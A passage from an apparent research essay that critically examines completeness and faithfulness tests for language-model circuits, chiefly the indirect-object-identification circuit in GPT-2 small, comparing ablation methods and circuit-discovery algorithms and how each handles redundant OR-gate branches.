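The researchers also changed their method of ablation. In *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, a companion post to the paper, they explain that they originally averaged each head's output over IOI prompts, and that knocking out the induction and duplicate token heads then had little effect. The minimality table cannot come from that version, because it shows the circuit's score falling from 2.62 to 0.60 when the duplicate token heads are removed. If one of the two figures for F(C) is left over from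 the earlier method, it is more likely to be 3.10, since averages that leak information about the task would tend to make the circuit look better. This is a guess, and small differences in the prompts or reference averages could also contribute to the discrepancy.

### Other measurements of the same circuit

Later measurements of faithfulness also differ. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) rebuilt the circuit as 1,041 connections between components, including MLPs. This version's logit difference is 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. That is about midway between the 74% and 87% implied by Wang and colleagues' two figures.

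Alexandre Variengien, one of the paper's authors, later retested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other prompts wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. In his first experiment, he left the MLPs on the circuit's paths intact and specified which heads feed the queries, keys and values of which others. The logit difference fell to 1.85, half its original value. When he allowed only direct interactions between the circuit's heads, it fell to 0.83, or 22% of the original. The results varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 2.13 in both experiments.

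Causal scrubbing tests a more detailed claim than the matched knockout does, because a circuit that lists all the right heads can still fail if the explanation connects them wrongly. The authors now consider causal scrubbing the more robust way to validate a circuit. In the discussion below the companion post, they also accept that their circuit is incomplete in a second sense, because they averaged over all prompts and did not study how the mechanism varies between them, although the logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40%. The model may use somewhat different circuits for different sentence templates, or be influenced by the fact that people are more likely to give a bone to a dog than to a person.

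The group knockouts by Vaidyanathan and colleagues include the case where K is the entire circuit. Noising the 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.07 more than noising every head did. The incompleteness score for K = C is therefore 1.07, with the model scoring below the circuit, so this point would lie under the diagonal on Wang and colleagues' plot. This means the greedy search did not find a second complete circuit that can do the task alone.

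## What a gap between circuit and model does and does not show

The greedy search found sets with incompleteness scores of up to 3.09. To conclude from such a score that the 26-head circuit leaves something out, we need four premises:

1. An explanation of a behaviour names every part that the model uses to produce it.
2. A correct explanation predicts what happens when researchers remove some of those parts.
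3. A knockout removes the task information that a component carries and does nothing else.
4. If the circuit and the model then behave differently, the difference comes from parts that the circuit does not name.

There are reasonable objections to all four premises, even premise 4, which looks safe because the two runs differ only outside the circuit. Components there work normally in one run and output their averages in the other, so the averages themselves could cause the gap. Premise 4 therefore relies on premise 3.

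### Whether dormant backups belong in an explanation

Premise 1 depends on what "use" means. If a backup head contributes nothing until another head fails, it seems odd to say that the intact model uses it. Niels and Iván give an example with two subtasks. Component A performs the first, and either B₁ or B₂ can perform the second. B₁ normally suppresses B₂, so B₂ acts only if B₁ is knocked out. The model scores 1 if it completes both subtasks and 0.5 if it completes only one.

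| Circuit C | F(C) | K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B₁} | 1 | {B₁} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {A, B₂} | 1 | {B₂} | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The two circuits get the same score, although only the first correctly lists what is working in the intact model. Only a circuit with all three components is complete. Niels and Iván call this a design decision that one can argue for or against.

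Whether an explanation needs to include B₂ depends on its purpose. It can leave B₂ out if it only has to describe how the intact model works, but someone who wants to disable the second subtask has to know about B₂, because deleting B₁ alone changes nothing.

In GPT-2 small, however, the backup heads as a group do contribute to the logit difference. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report in *Slaying the Hydra* that noising the backup name movers lowers it by 0.74, compared with only 0.14 for the name movers they back up.

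The ranking reverses when later components can't compensate. Vaidyanathan and colleagues hold some of these components, which they call witnesses, at their normal values and average the effect over many choices of which components to noise and which to hold. The name movers then score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. These averages include runs with other heads noised, so 0.60 is not simply what the backups contribute to the intact model. But the 0.74 comes from an otherwise intact model, so at least some of the eight backups belong in the circuit even if "use" excludes dormant parts.

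### Behaviour under damage

Under Premise 2, an explanation must cover damaged models. One could object that an account of how GPT-2 small chooses a name need not describe what happens after someone removes five of its heads. The damaged model is in effect a different network, whose later heads receive inputs they normally would not.

The incompleteness scores come from damaged models, but so does the evidence for the circuit. Wang and colleagues found the heads by replacing their outputs, and they measured F(C) with 118 of the 144 heads knocked out. The four greedy sets they list contain between four and seven heads, so M \ K is much closer to the intact model than C is. It would be inconsistent to dismiss the incompleteness scores for coming from a damaged model and still accept the 87% faithfulness score.

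The objection is stronger when researchers claim only that a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, because a large gap does not refute that claim. Wang and colleagues claimed more, since they wanted the circuit and the model to stay similar under knockouts. Some later studies also evaluate their circuits with this subset-knockout criterion, including *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which examines how a language model adds one to the answer of every sum.

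### What else a knockout does

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. Deletion removes information that later components need, while spoofing adds misleading information. This misleading information may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or combine with other activations into a pattern that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion is evidence of what the component contributed.

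We can estimate how much of the harm is spoofing by comparing each method with the constant that does the least harm. This constant also carries no information about the prompt, so any extra harm from another method must be spoofing. On the IOI task, for the median head or MLP, the best constant does 11% as much harm as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. The figure is 32% for averages over prompts with unrelated names, the kind Wang and colleagues used, so about two thirds of the harm measured with those averages comes from the replacement value. These figures cover the model's predictions for every word, so spoofing may affect the difference between the two names less.

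Spoofing affects the two sides of the completeness test unequally. If K contains five heads, the test knocks out those five in the model, but in the circuit run it also knocks out the 118 heads outside the circuit, 123 in all. Suppose those 118 heads contribute nothing to the task, but every knockout lowers the logit difference by 0.01 through spoofing. The total drop from spoofing is then 0.05 in the model and 1.23 in the circuit run, so the gap is 1.18 even though nothing is missing from the circuit.

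Harm of this simple kind cannot explain the score of 3.09, because it would also appear when K is empty. In that case, the circuit run has 118 heads knocked out and the model has none, and the measured gap is 0.46, or 0.94 if we use the lower of Wang and colleagues' two values for F(C). The gap after removing K equals the original gap plus an interaction, so the interaction must be at least 2.15 in size.

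That interaction could still be partly an artefact. An abnormal activation might have little effect while the name movers dominate the output, but a large one once they are removed. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with fitted constants, but the best constants depend on which other components they knock out, so each K would need its own set. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead fits one constant per component in advance, using at most 1,000 training steps for each. This is computationally feasible, but a constant fitted for removing one head may not suit a run with 123 heads removed.

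### How far faithfulness moves with the method

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers must make in an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies, including Wang and colleagues', and no two matched on all six.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' faithfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, heads, neurons or smaller units | Heads |
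| What to ablate | Whole components, connections between them, or full paths from input to output | Whole components |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, noise or another prompt's activation | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only those that the circuit specifies | Specified positions |
| Direction | Noising or denoising | Noising |
| Which part to alter | The circuit or everything else | Everything else |

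They then varied the test of the IOI circuit, which had given the original figure of 87%:

| Change | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Rises, in one version to a median well above 100% |
| Use activations from individual ABC prompts instead of the mean | Falls, although the drop is statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Falls |
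| Average over more ABC prompts | Rises steadily |
| Put the repeated name first ("John and Mary ... John") | Higher than with the other order |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises |

The first change matters most for Wang and colleagues' claim. They specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions but tested it by knocking out whole heads. Such a test leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those outside the circuit. The version that best matches their claim has a median well above 100%, which means the circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the model does.

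The last change only concerns arithmetic. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. The model and the circuit both average 2.5, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the ratios for the individual prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, a few prompts have scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's logit difference on them is close to zero.

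Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. One recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When every component is mean-ablated, the model is right about a third of the time, which is chance. When the activations are instead replaced with ones from prompts about athletes in a different sport, the model is never right, because the replacements push it towards a wrong answer. The published circuit also scores zero under this second ablation, although it was meant to show where recall happens, not to be the full circuit.

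In a small compiled model, where researchers know the exact algorithm, the choice of ablation even changes which circuit is correct. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection, but resample ablation leaves it intact, so the circuit can omit the connection. An earlier study tested three circuit-finding methods that use resample ablation, but scored them against the correct circuit for zero ablation, and all three seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the correct circuit for resample ablation, and each one scored perfectly. They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until researchers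 also specify the ablation.

No ablation method is always stricter than the others. Resample ablation gives the IOI circuit lower scores than mean ablation does. But in early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), activation patching made good scores much easier to get, while mean ablation produced more complete circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats scores under resample ablation as an upper bound on what a circuit can do alone. The difference may depend on the replacement prompt. A closely matched prompt leaves most useful information in place, while one with a different answer adds a competing signal.

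Some results hold when the ablation method changes. In the study of off-by-one sums, knocking out the key heads reduced accuracy on those sums to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the researchers used zero ablation, mean ablation or their own method. The main conclusions of *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also held under zero and mean ablation. These findings are large effects or broad comparisons, so they don't contradict Miller and colleagues, whose results mainly cast doubt on exact scores.

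### Subtracting two uncertain measurements

The incompleteness score is the difference between two measurements made under ablation. If a change of method can move F(C \ K) by up to 0.5 and F(M \ K) by up to 0.1, it can move the score by up to 0.6. Errors that affect both measurements equally would cancel, but there is little reason to expect equal errors when one run has 123 heads knocked out and the other has five.

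The sign of the gap is also uncertain when the gap is small. With whole-head mean ablation and K empty, the circuit scores below the model, which suggests the components outside it help on balance. Ablating connections instead can put the circuit above the model, which suggests the omitted connections do harm on balance. The reported score is an absolute value, so it would not show this reversal.

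A score of 0.5 on the IOI circuit therefore means little on its own, because it is about as large as the difference between Wang and colleagues' own two figures for F(C). A score of 3.09 is much harder to attribute to the choice of method, which would have to shift the two measurements by a combined 87% of the model's full logit difference. The most direct check would be to repeat the greedy search with a different ablation, but nobody seems to have done so.

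### What to add, and how finely to divide the model

Even if a gap comes from components outside the circuit, adding them may not be the best response. In Niels and Iván's example, component A does the task and two others output constants of +1 and −1. The circuit {A, +1} fails the completeness test because it lacks the −1. Adding the −1 would fix it, but so would removing the +1, since A is complete by itself. They find it strange that removing a component can make an incomplete circuit complete, and point out that the test doesn't measure whether adding one would help.

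The two constants pass the minimality test only if we treat them as separate components. This finer division hides unnecessary parts, although one would expect it to expose them. If we add a component that sums the two constants before passing them on, the full model is no longer minimal, because removing the sum does no harm.

Some researchers divide transformers into layers, and others into heads, neurons or connections. A circuit that is minimal at one of these levels may not be minimal at another, even for the same model and behaviour.

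Their example also depends on zero ablation, which they assume for simplicity. Mean ablation would replace each constant with itself, so knocking out either one would have no effect. The circuit {A, +1} would then be complete, and neither constant would pass the minimality test. The problem would return only if the two outputs varied from prompt to prompt and still cancelled each other.

### One bad set among 67 million

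The last objection is that the gap of 3.09 is real but may not matter much. Knocking out each of ten random subsets and each whole class of heads produced small gaps, and only a search for bad cases found large ones. A circuit that matches the model after most knockouts might still be a good explanation.

Selection can exaggerate a score, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, but it is unlikely to account for much here. The model's logit difference has a standard deviation of about 40%, or 1.4, so an average over even 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.14. Rescoring the highest-scoring sets on new prompts would settle the question and would take little compute.

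Gaps should also be rare if the circuit is missing a branch of an OR gate, since only the few subsets that contain every listed branch can reveal the omission. Averaging over subsets would almost completely hide the omission that the test is meant to find. For a similar reason, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso look for the prompts on which a circuit and its model differ most, instead of relying on average agreement (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024).

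The worst case can still be a poor way to compare circuits. The 13-head and 26-head circuits have similar maximum scores, although the larger one does much better on random subsets and whole classes. A random baseline would help. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections. For the completeness test, researchers could similarly add 13 random heads to the 13-head circuit and see whether the heads that Wang and colleagues added do better.

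### What each result supports

A large gap that persists with new prompts and a different ablation shows that components outside the circuit affect the behaviour once K is removed. If the model scores higher than the circuit, those components help on balance. The gap does not identify them or show that they were active before the knockout, and they may not be specific to the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit when the researchers used one common method to find the circuits. With another, the difference was 5.4 points.

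Small gaps on a sample of subsets don't rule out large gaps on many others. If ten random subsets all have small gaps, we can be 95% confident only that fewer than 26% of all subsets have large ones. For a 26-head circuit, that could still be about 17 million subsets. Small gaps when whole classes of heads are knocked out one at a time add evidence that the circuit isn't missing heads that could replace a single class, but not that it isn't missing a branch whose effect appears only when two classes are knocked out together.

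Small gaps on every set K of circuit heads would be strong evidence against a missing OR branch. If no gap exceeds ε, the interaction between any K and the components outside the circuit is at most 2ε, because it is the difference between two gaps. When K is the whole circuit, the components outside it must also perform within ε of a model with every head knocked out. The circuit would then predict the model's average behaviour after the removal of any set of circuit heads, for that task and that ablation. Omitted components could still cancel one another, and the circuit could still contain unnecessary heads, since even the full model, treated as its own circuit, has no gaps.

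## Simpler tests that also go by the name of completeness

Researchers can't check every subset of a realistic circuit, so several later studies use tests that need far fewer runs. Some of these studies still call the result completeness.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that scoring every subset is intractable and that randomly sampling subsets is unreliable. The point about sampling is fair, since a few random subsets would almost never expose a missing branch of a large OR gate. But Wang and colleagues found their large gaps with a greedy search, to which this objection doesn't apply.

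### Removing the whole circuit

Yu and colleagues redefine completeness as the task performance of the circuit's complement, which is the model with the circuit removed. If the circuit is complete, the complement should do no better than chance.

In the original criterion, this corresponds to the single choice K = C, for which the incompleteness score is roughly the size of F(M \ C), the behaviour that survives the removal. For a circuit C = {a} that is missing the other component b, the three basic gates give:

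| Gate | F(C) | F(M \ C) | Result of the removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 | 4 | Incomplete |
| AND | 0 | 0 | Complete |
| Adder | 2 | 2 | Incomplete |

The result for the AND gate is wrong. The circuit can't do the task at all, but it passes because removing any one necessary component breaks the model. A removal test therefore has to be paired with a test of what the circuit can do alone, and Yu and colleagues report both. These are their accuracies for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, where chance is 50%:

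| Method that found the circuit | Circuit alone | Model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| DiscoGP, connections only | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, connections and weights | 100% | 49.2% |

ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, works backwards from the output and keeps the connections whose replacement changes the result most. Its circuit performs near chance alone, and the model performs near chance without it, so the circuit behaves like half of an AND gate. The pattern is similar on a factual recall task, where ACDC's circuit is right 0.1% of the time and the model without it is right 5% of the time.

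Yu and colleagues' own method, DiscoGP, learns which parts to keep by minimising a loss with three terms. The first is lower when the circuit gives the model's answer, the second when the complement spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, and the third when the circuit is smaller. DiscoGP therefore trains its circuits to pass the removal test, so their success is less surprising than it would be for circuits found without it.

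The comparison also depends on the type of knockout. Yu and colleagues set removed parts to zero, whereas ACDC chooses connections by patching in other activations. Miller and colleagues showed that under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include the parts that make the model output a name at all. ACDC's patching does not require those parts. Zeroing can also damage the model so badly that its accuracy falls to chance, 50%, whether or not the removed circuit contained the whole mechanism. Removing random circuits of the same size would help distinguish these cases.

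Yu and colleagues defend zeroing by arguing that patched activations stay too close to the originals. On the IOI task, the cosine similarity to the originals is 0.943 for averages and 0.996 for activations from another prompt, compared with 0.597 for activations from an unrelated sentence. They infer that patching leaves most of the task information in place. That doesn't follow, because we would expect high similarity from a good replacement prompt, which changes only the detail that determines the answer.

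### A missing branch behind a shared component

Testing the circuit alone and the model without it catches a missing input to any of the three basic gates. But the pair can still fail when redundant branches depend on a common earlier component. Let F = 4·s·max(a, b), where both branches need s, and suppose the circuit C = {s, a} is missing b:

| K | F(C \ K) | F(M \ K) | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
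| ∅ | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| {s} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {a} | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| {s, a} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit is faithful, and removing it destroys the behaviour. Only knocking out K = {a} exposes the missing branch, because this removes the listed branch and leaves the shared component working.

The IOI circuit has a similar structure, with the S-inhibition heads in the position of s. Removing the whole circuit removes those heads too, so an unlisted name mover would lose the signal it needs and the test would miss it. This may partly explain why the score for K = C is only 1.07, far below the greedy search's 3.09. All four greedy sets that Wang and colleagues list leave at least three of the four S-inhibition heads in place. However, the two scores aren't strictly comparable because they come from studies with different replacement values.

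### Statistical tests and random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes five statistical tests, none of which requires a search over subsets. It treats a circuit as a set of connections and replaces the signal on each removed connection with the signal from a similar prompt with different key words. The first three tests in the table check for an ideal circuit, and the last two are more lenient.

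| Test | Measurement | Reference | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | How often the circuit outscores the model | An even split, give or take 10 percentage points | Fails |
| Independence | Whether the complement's scores depend on the model's, prompt by prompt | The same scores paired at random | Fails |
| Minimality | The effect of removing each connection from the circuit | The effect of removing connections from randomly added paths | Fails |
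| Sufficiency | The circuit's faithfulness | Random circuits of a chosen size | Passes |
| Partial necessity | The damage from removing the circuit | The damage from removing random circuits of the same size | Passes |

The independence test is a more sensitive version of whole-circuit removal. When the strength of the behaviour varies between prompts, the test detects that a circuit is missing one branch of an OR gate, because that branch still reproduces the model's score on every prompt after the circuit is removed. It also detects a missing adder input, which supplies a fixed share of each score. It does not detect a missing half of an AND gate, because the complement then scores zero on every prompt, and a constant score is independent of the model's score.

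Comparing prompts one by one can also reveal a missing component whose effects cancel in the average, because the complement's scores still track the model's. But the scores may vary together for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism, for instance if the model prefers some names to others. A circuit also passes whenever there are too few data to reveal a dependence, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

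For the two lenient tests, they build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it has a chosen number of connections. They draw 100 of these circuits and test whether the proposed circuit beats a random one at least 90% of the time. In a large model where only a and b matter to the task, most small random circuits contain neither. One branch of an OR gate therefore passes the sufficiency test. One input to an adder also passes, because its gap of 2 is smaller than the gap of 4 that random circuits usually have. Half of an AND gate fails because it does no better than a random circuit.

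The IOI circuit is more faithful than random circuits that are 90% of the model's size. This is less demanding than it sounds, because even a large random circuit will almost certainly omit some of the IOI circuit's connections. The version in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery* has 1,041 connections, and a random circuit that kept each one with a probability of 90% would keep them all about once in 10^48 attempts.

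Partial necessity has nearly the opposite pattern. Removing one branch of an OR gate does no more damage than removing random connections, so the circuit fails the test, which reveals the redundancy. Removing one input to an AND gate or an adder does more damage than removing a random set of connections, so the circuit passes.

The researchers found that removing the IOI circuit did significantly more damage than removing random sets drawn either from outside the circuit or from the whole model. But when they replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing the entire model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. They conclude that damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality. The group knockouts by Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that without the circuit, the remaining heads push towards the wrong name, which would take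 the output further from the intact model's than having no working heads.

### Removing connections one by one

The minimality test can penalise a circuit for being complete. Unlike Wang and colleagues' version, it removes each connection individually from an otherwise intact circuit. Either branch of an OR gate can preserve the behaviour without the other, so the test marks both as unnecessary, even though deleting both would remove the behaviour.

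The researchers also removed connections from the IOI circuit cumulatively, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about 20% of the connections with little change in faithfulness. Some of these may be irrelevant, but others could be backup routes, whose loss can't be detected by measuring faithfulness.

Faithfulness didn't decline steadily as the researchers removed more components, and they mention the negative name movers as an example of components that cause this. In the model F = 3a + 2p − 2n, for instance, removing n opens a gap, and removing p as well closes it. A small gap partway through therefore doesn't show that everything removed so far was irrelevant.

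### Searching again after deleting the circuit

Another approach is to delete the circuit and rerun the method that found it. If the method finds a second faithful circuit among the remaining connections, the first one was not the only way to do the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term "strong circuit non-uniqueness" for a model in which two circuits each preserve task performance but overlap very little. The two branches of an OR gate are the simplest case.

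*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) applies this test to a task about living and non-living things. A prompt such as "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a noun for a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" by an inanimate noun. The metric is the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of inanimate nouns.

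To find circuits, they used a gradient-based method that estimates the effect of each connection, and kept the strongest connections until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. They then deleted this circuit and searched again. In a separate run, they deleted only its 20 strongest connections. Faithfulness in the table is the share of the difference recovered:

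| Model | Original circuit | Best new circuit after deleting the original | Best new circuit after deleting the top 20 | Whole remaining model after deleting the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.862 | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.921 | 0.0002 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.879 | 0.0001 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.856 | 0.00003 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Punzo and colleagues take this to support the claim that the circuit is necessary and not one of many equivalent alternatives. They add that it doesn't rule out every form of distributed redundancy. A backup might appear only with a different objective or different prompts, or it might need a much larger set of connections than their search looked for.

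There is also reason to expect these results even if the models contain backups. The last two columns are nearly the same, so the new search recovered little more than the remaining model could already do. Searching again helps locate a surviving branch, but it can reveal a hidden branch only if other remaining components were cancelling its effect. The first MLP, especially its connection from the input, was also among the most important parts of the circuits. If every route to the answer passes through that connection, deleting it disables all the backups too, just as removing s disables b.

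Deleting other groups of 20 highly ranked connections did much less harm. The most damaging group of neighbouring ranks still left between 58% and 74% of the behaviour, depending on the model. This could reflect a shared entry point followed by many partly replaceable connections, or a circuit that adds many small inputs. A more informative experiment would delete the later parts of the circuit, leave the entry point intact and then search again.

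### Counting a part that matters in any ablated model

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, state a stricter definition than the original. They call a parameter relevant to a behaviour if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model. A complete circuit contains every relevant parameter.

Chang and Bergen allow ablations anywhere in the model, not just inside the circuit, so their test catches omitted components whose effects cancel. In the model F = 3a + 2p − 2n, ablating either p or n alone changes F, so both are relevant and the circuit {a} is incomplete.

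Any circuit that meets the stricter definition also meets the original one. Removing the parts outside C from M \ K one at a time leaves C \ K. Under the stricter definition, none of these parts matters in any ablated model, so F stays the same at each step, and F(M \ K) = F(C \ K) for every K.

Checking this definition would take even more computation, though. GPT-2 small has about 85 million parameters that the researchers could include or exclude, so there are 2 to that power possible ablations. In practice, the definition would also need a threshold, because almost every parameter probably changes the output slightly in some damaged model.

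Chang and Bergen therefore test only for necessity and sufficiency. They study bigram prediction, or predicting the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the non-embedding parameters makes predictions that have a 0.959 correlation with real bigram statistics. Deleting this subnetwork badly damages the model's general predictions, while deleting a random one of the same size has almost no effect.

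The subnetwork is sufficient for bigram prediction, but the deletion shows that it is necessary for a different behaviour, good prediction in general. Other parameters might also be able to produce bigram predictions, so Chang and Bergen accept that their subnetworks may be incomplete. They don't need completeness, because they want a simple working base to which researchers can add other circuits.

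### Two other uses of the word in one study

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn to label sentences from examples in the prompt. The labels are often invented words such as "foo" and "bar". The paper's main measure is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

In one of their two tests of completeness, Gao and Gao keep only the circuit's heads at the final position and replace the rest. Neither test is a matched knockout. In Qwen3-4B, with labels such as "foo" and "bar", a 79-head circuit had a margin 0.28 below the intact model's 0.55, while a 189-head circuit scored 0.89 above the intact model. Gao and Gao call the circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the other heads in those layers helps rather than hurts.

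This is the case K = ∅, which earlier sections call faithfulness. The larger circuit is also less faithful when measured by the absolute gap. The heads outside that circuit lower the margin on balance, so a full account of the model's behaviour would have to include some of them.

In the other sense, completeness means that groups of heads chosen on one set of prompts have the same effect on new prompts. Knocking out 20 heads that look up earlier labels lowered the margin on new prompts by 0.74, while knocking out 20 random heads raised it by 0.02. This test guards against overfitting but doesn't check for missing heads.

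Gao and Gao also acknowledge that they didn't run Wang and colleagues' conditional minimality test, which can show a head's importance by measuring its effect after other heads have been removed. Removing any one of these lookup heads causes a drop of no more than 0.09. An adder could produce this pattern, since 20 contributions averaging 0.037 add up to 0.74, but so could partly redundant heads. Removing each head after the other 19 would help distinguish them, because its effect would stay the same in an adder but grow if the heads were redundant.

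They do have some evidence that the heads aren't interchangeable. When the labels were rarer invented words, knocking out 17 of the 20 heads lowered the margin by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the other three recovered only about half the loss.

### Which omissions each test detects

In the table, b is the missing component. The circuit is {a} for the three basic gates and {s, a} for the OR gate whose branches share an earlier component s. The entries hold if the rest of the model has no effect on the task and the strength of the behaviour varies between prompts. The table leaves out the statistical minimality test, which checks for unnecessary connections instead of missing ones.

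| Test | OR | AND | Adder | OR behind a shared component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alone (faithfulness) | Misses | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Sufficiency against small random circuits | Misses | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Whole-circuit removal | Detects | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Independence | Detects | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Partial necessity against small random circuits | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses |
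| New search after deletion | Detects | Misses | Detects | Misses |
| Matched knockout for every K | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Relevance in any ablated model | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |

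## Finding every branch of an OR gate during circuit discovery

Researchers can test a circuit for completeness only after finding it, often with an automatic search that chooses its connections. The common search methods are almost certain to miss branches of an OR gate.

### Greedy removal keeps the last branch it tests

ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with the whole model and removes connections one at a time, working from the output back towards the input. For each connection it does the following:

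1. Replace the signal on the connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, leaving all earlier removals in place.
2. Measure how far the circuit's predictions now are from the model's. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise restore it.

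The OR gate F = 4·max(a, b) shows what this does to redundant branches, using the fall in F in place of the divergence:

| Order of testing | First test | Second test | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b | F stays at 4, so a goes | F falls to 0, so b stays | {b} |
| b, then a | F stays at 4, so b goes | F falls to 0, so a stays | {a} |

With ten equivalent branches, ACDC would discard nine and keep whichever it tested last. When one of two branches is weaker, ACDC still can't keep both, whatever the testing order or threshold. Let F = 4·max(a, 0.7b), and suppose ACDC tests branch a first. Removing a lowers F by 1.2. If the threshold is higher than that, ACDC removes a and keeps only the weaker branch, b. If the threshold is lower, ACDC keeps a and then removes b, because removing b doesn't change F.

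Going over the circuit again doesn't help either. One algorithm in Hadad and colleagues' study makes repeated passes until it can't remove any single component without losing faithfulness, but it never puts a component back.

The search in *LAWFUL* (2026) first adds components until the circuit performs well enough. It then prunes that circuit in eight random orders and returns the smallest result. Both stages favor leaving out an OR gate's second branch, because it makes the circuit larger without improving performance once the first branch is included.

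By default, ACDC tests later layers first. On the IOI task, it therefore tests the connections from heads in layers 10 and 11 to the output before it tests name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Most of the backup heads are in layers 10 and 11, so ACDC should discard them early, while the name movers are still intact. The circuit it found at one threshold is consistent with this. All nine of its heads belong to the 26-head circuit, and the paper does not list backup heads among their classes.

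### Gradient scores and learned masks

Testing connections one by one is slow, so many researchers estimate their effects from gradients. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in a connection's signal between the two prompts by the slope of the output with respect to that signal. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for every connection.

The slope is misleading when a gate is saturated. A network can build an OR gate as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. With both inputs at 1, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, and a small change in either input leaves the output at 1. Both slopes are therefore zero, and EAP misses both branches. In a corrupted run, where both inputs are 0, the slopes are 1:

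| Gate | Formula | Slope in the clean run | Slope in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 0 | 1 |
| AND | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Adder | x + y | 1 | 1 |

A variant called EAP-IG, which Punzo and colleagues used in their search for backup circuits, averages the slope over several points between the two runs. In this OR gate, the slope is 1 over the first half of that path and 0 over the second, so each branch gets half the credit. The complete failure to detect OR gates therefore comes from measuring the slope at the clean run, not from using gradients in general.

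Learned masks are a third approach. The method attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each connection or component, which blends its clean signal with a corrupted one. It then trains these numbers to keep the circuit faithful and small, and finally rounds them. If the loss is the faithfulness gap plus a penalty λ for each connection, the OR gate gives:

| Circuit | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither branch | 4 |
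| {a} | λ |
| {b} | λ |
| {a, b} | 2λ |

Any positive penalty below 4 favours a single branch. The two one-branch circuits tie, so the mask's starting values determine which one is selected. DiscoGP, Yu and colleagues' mask method, is an exception because its loss also rewards circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour, which favours {a, b}.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports this limitation of ACDC in an appendix. It builds an OR gate from two attention heads and an MLP in a one-layer transformer and runs three methods on it. ACDC found one of the two inputs, a gradient-based method found neither, and a mask method found one plus several unnecessary nodes, some of which the researchers could not explain. They say that many easy fixes exist, but they prioritize explaining real language models, where it is less clear which improvements would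 help most.

### Combining noising and denoising

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose a fix that works with all three kinds of search. They start from two corollaries, as they call them. The first is the asymmetry from the simple gates: noising recovers complete AND and adder gates, and denoising recovers complete OR and adder gates. The second concerns the smallest sets of connections that achieve the best possible faithfulness or completeness:

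| Gate | Smallest set for faithfulness | Smallest set for completeness |
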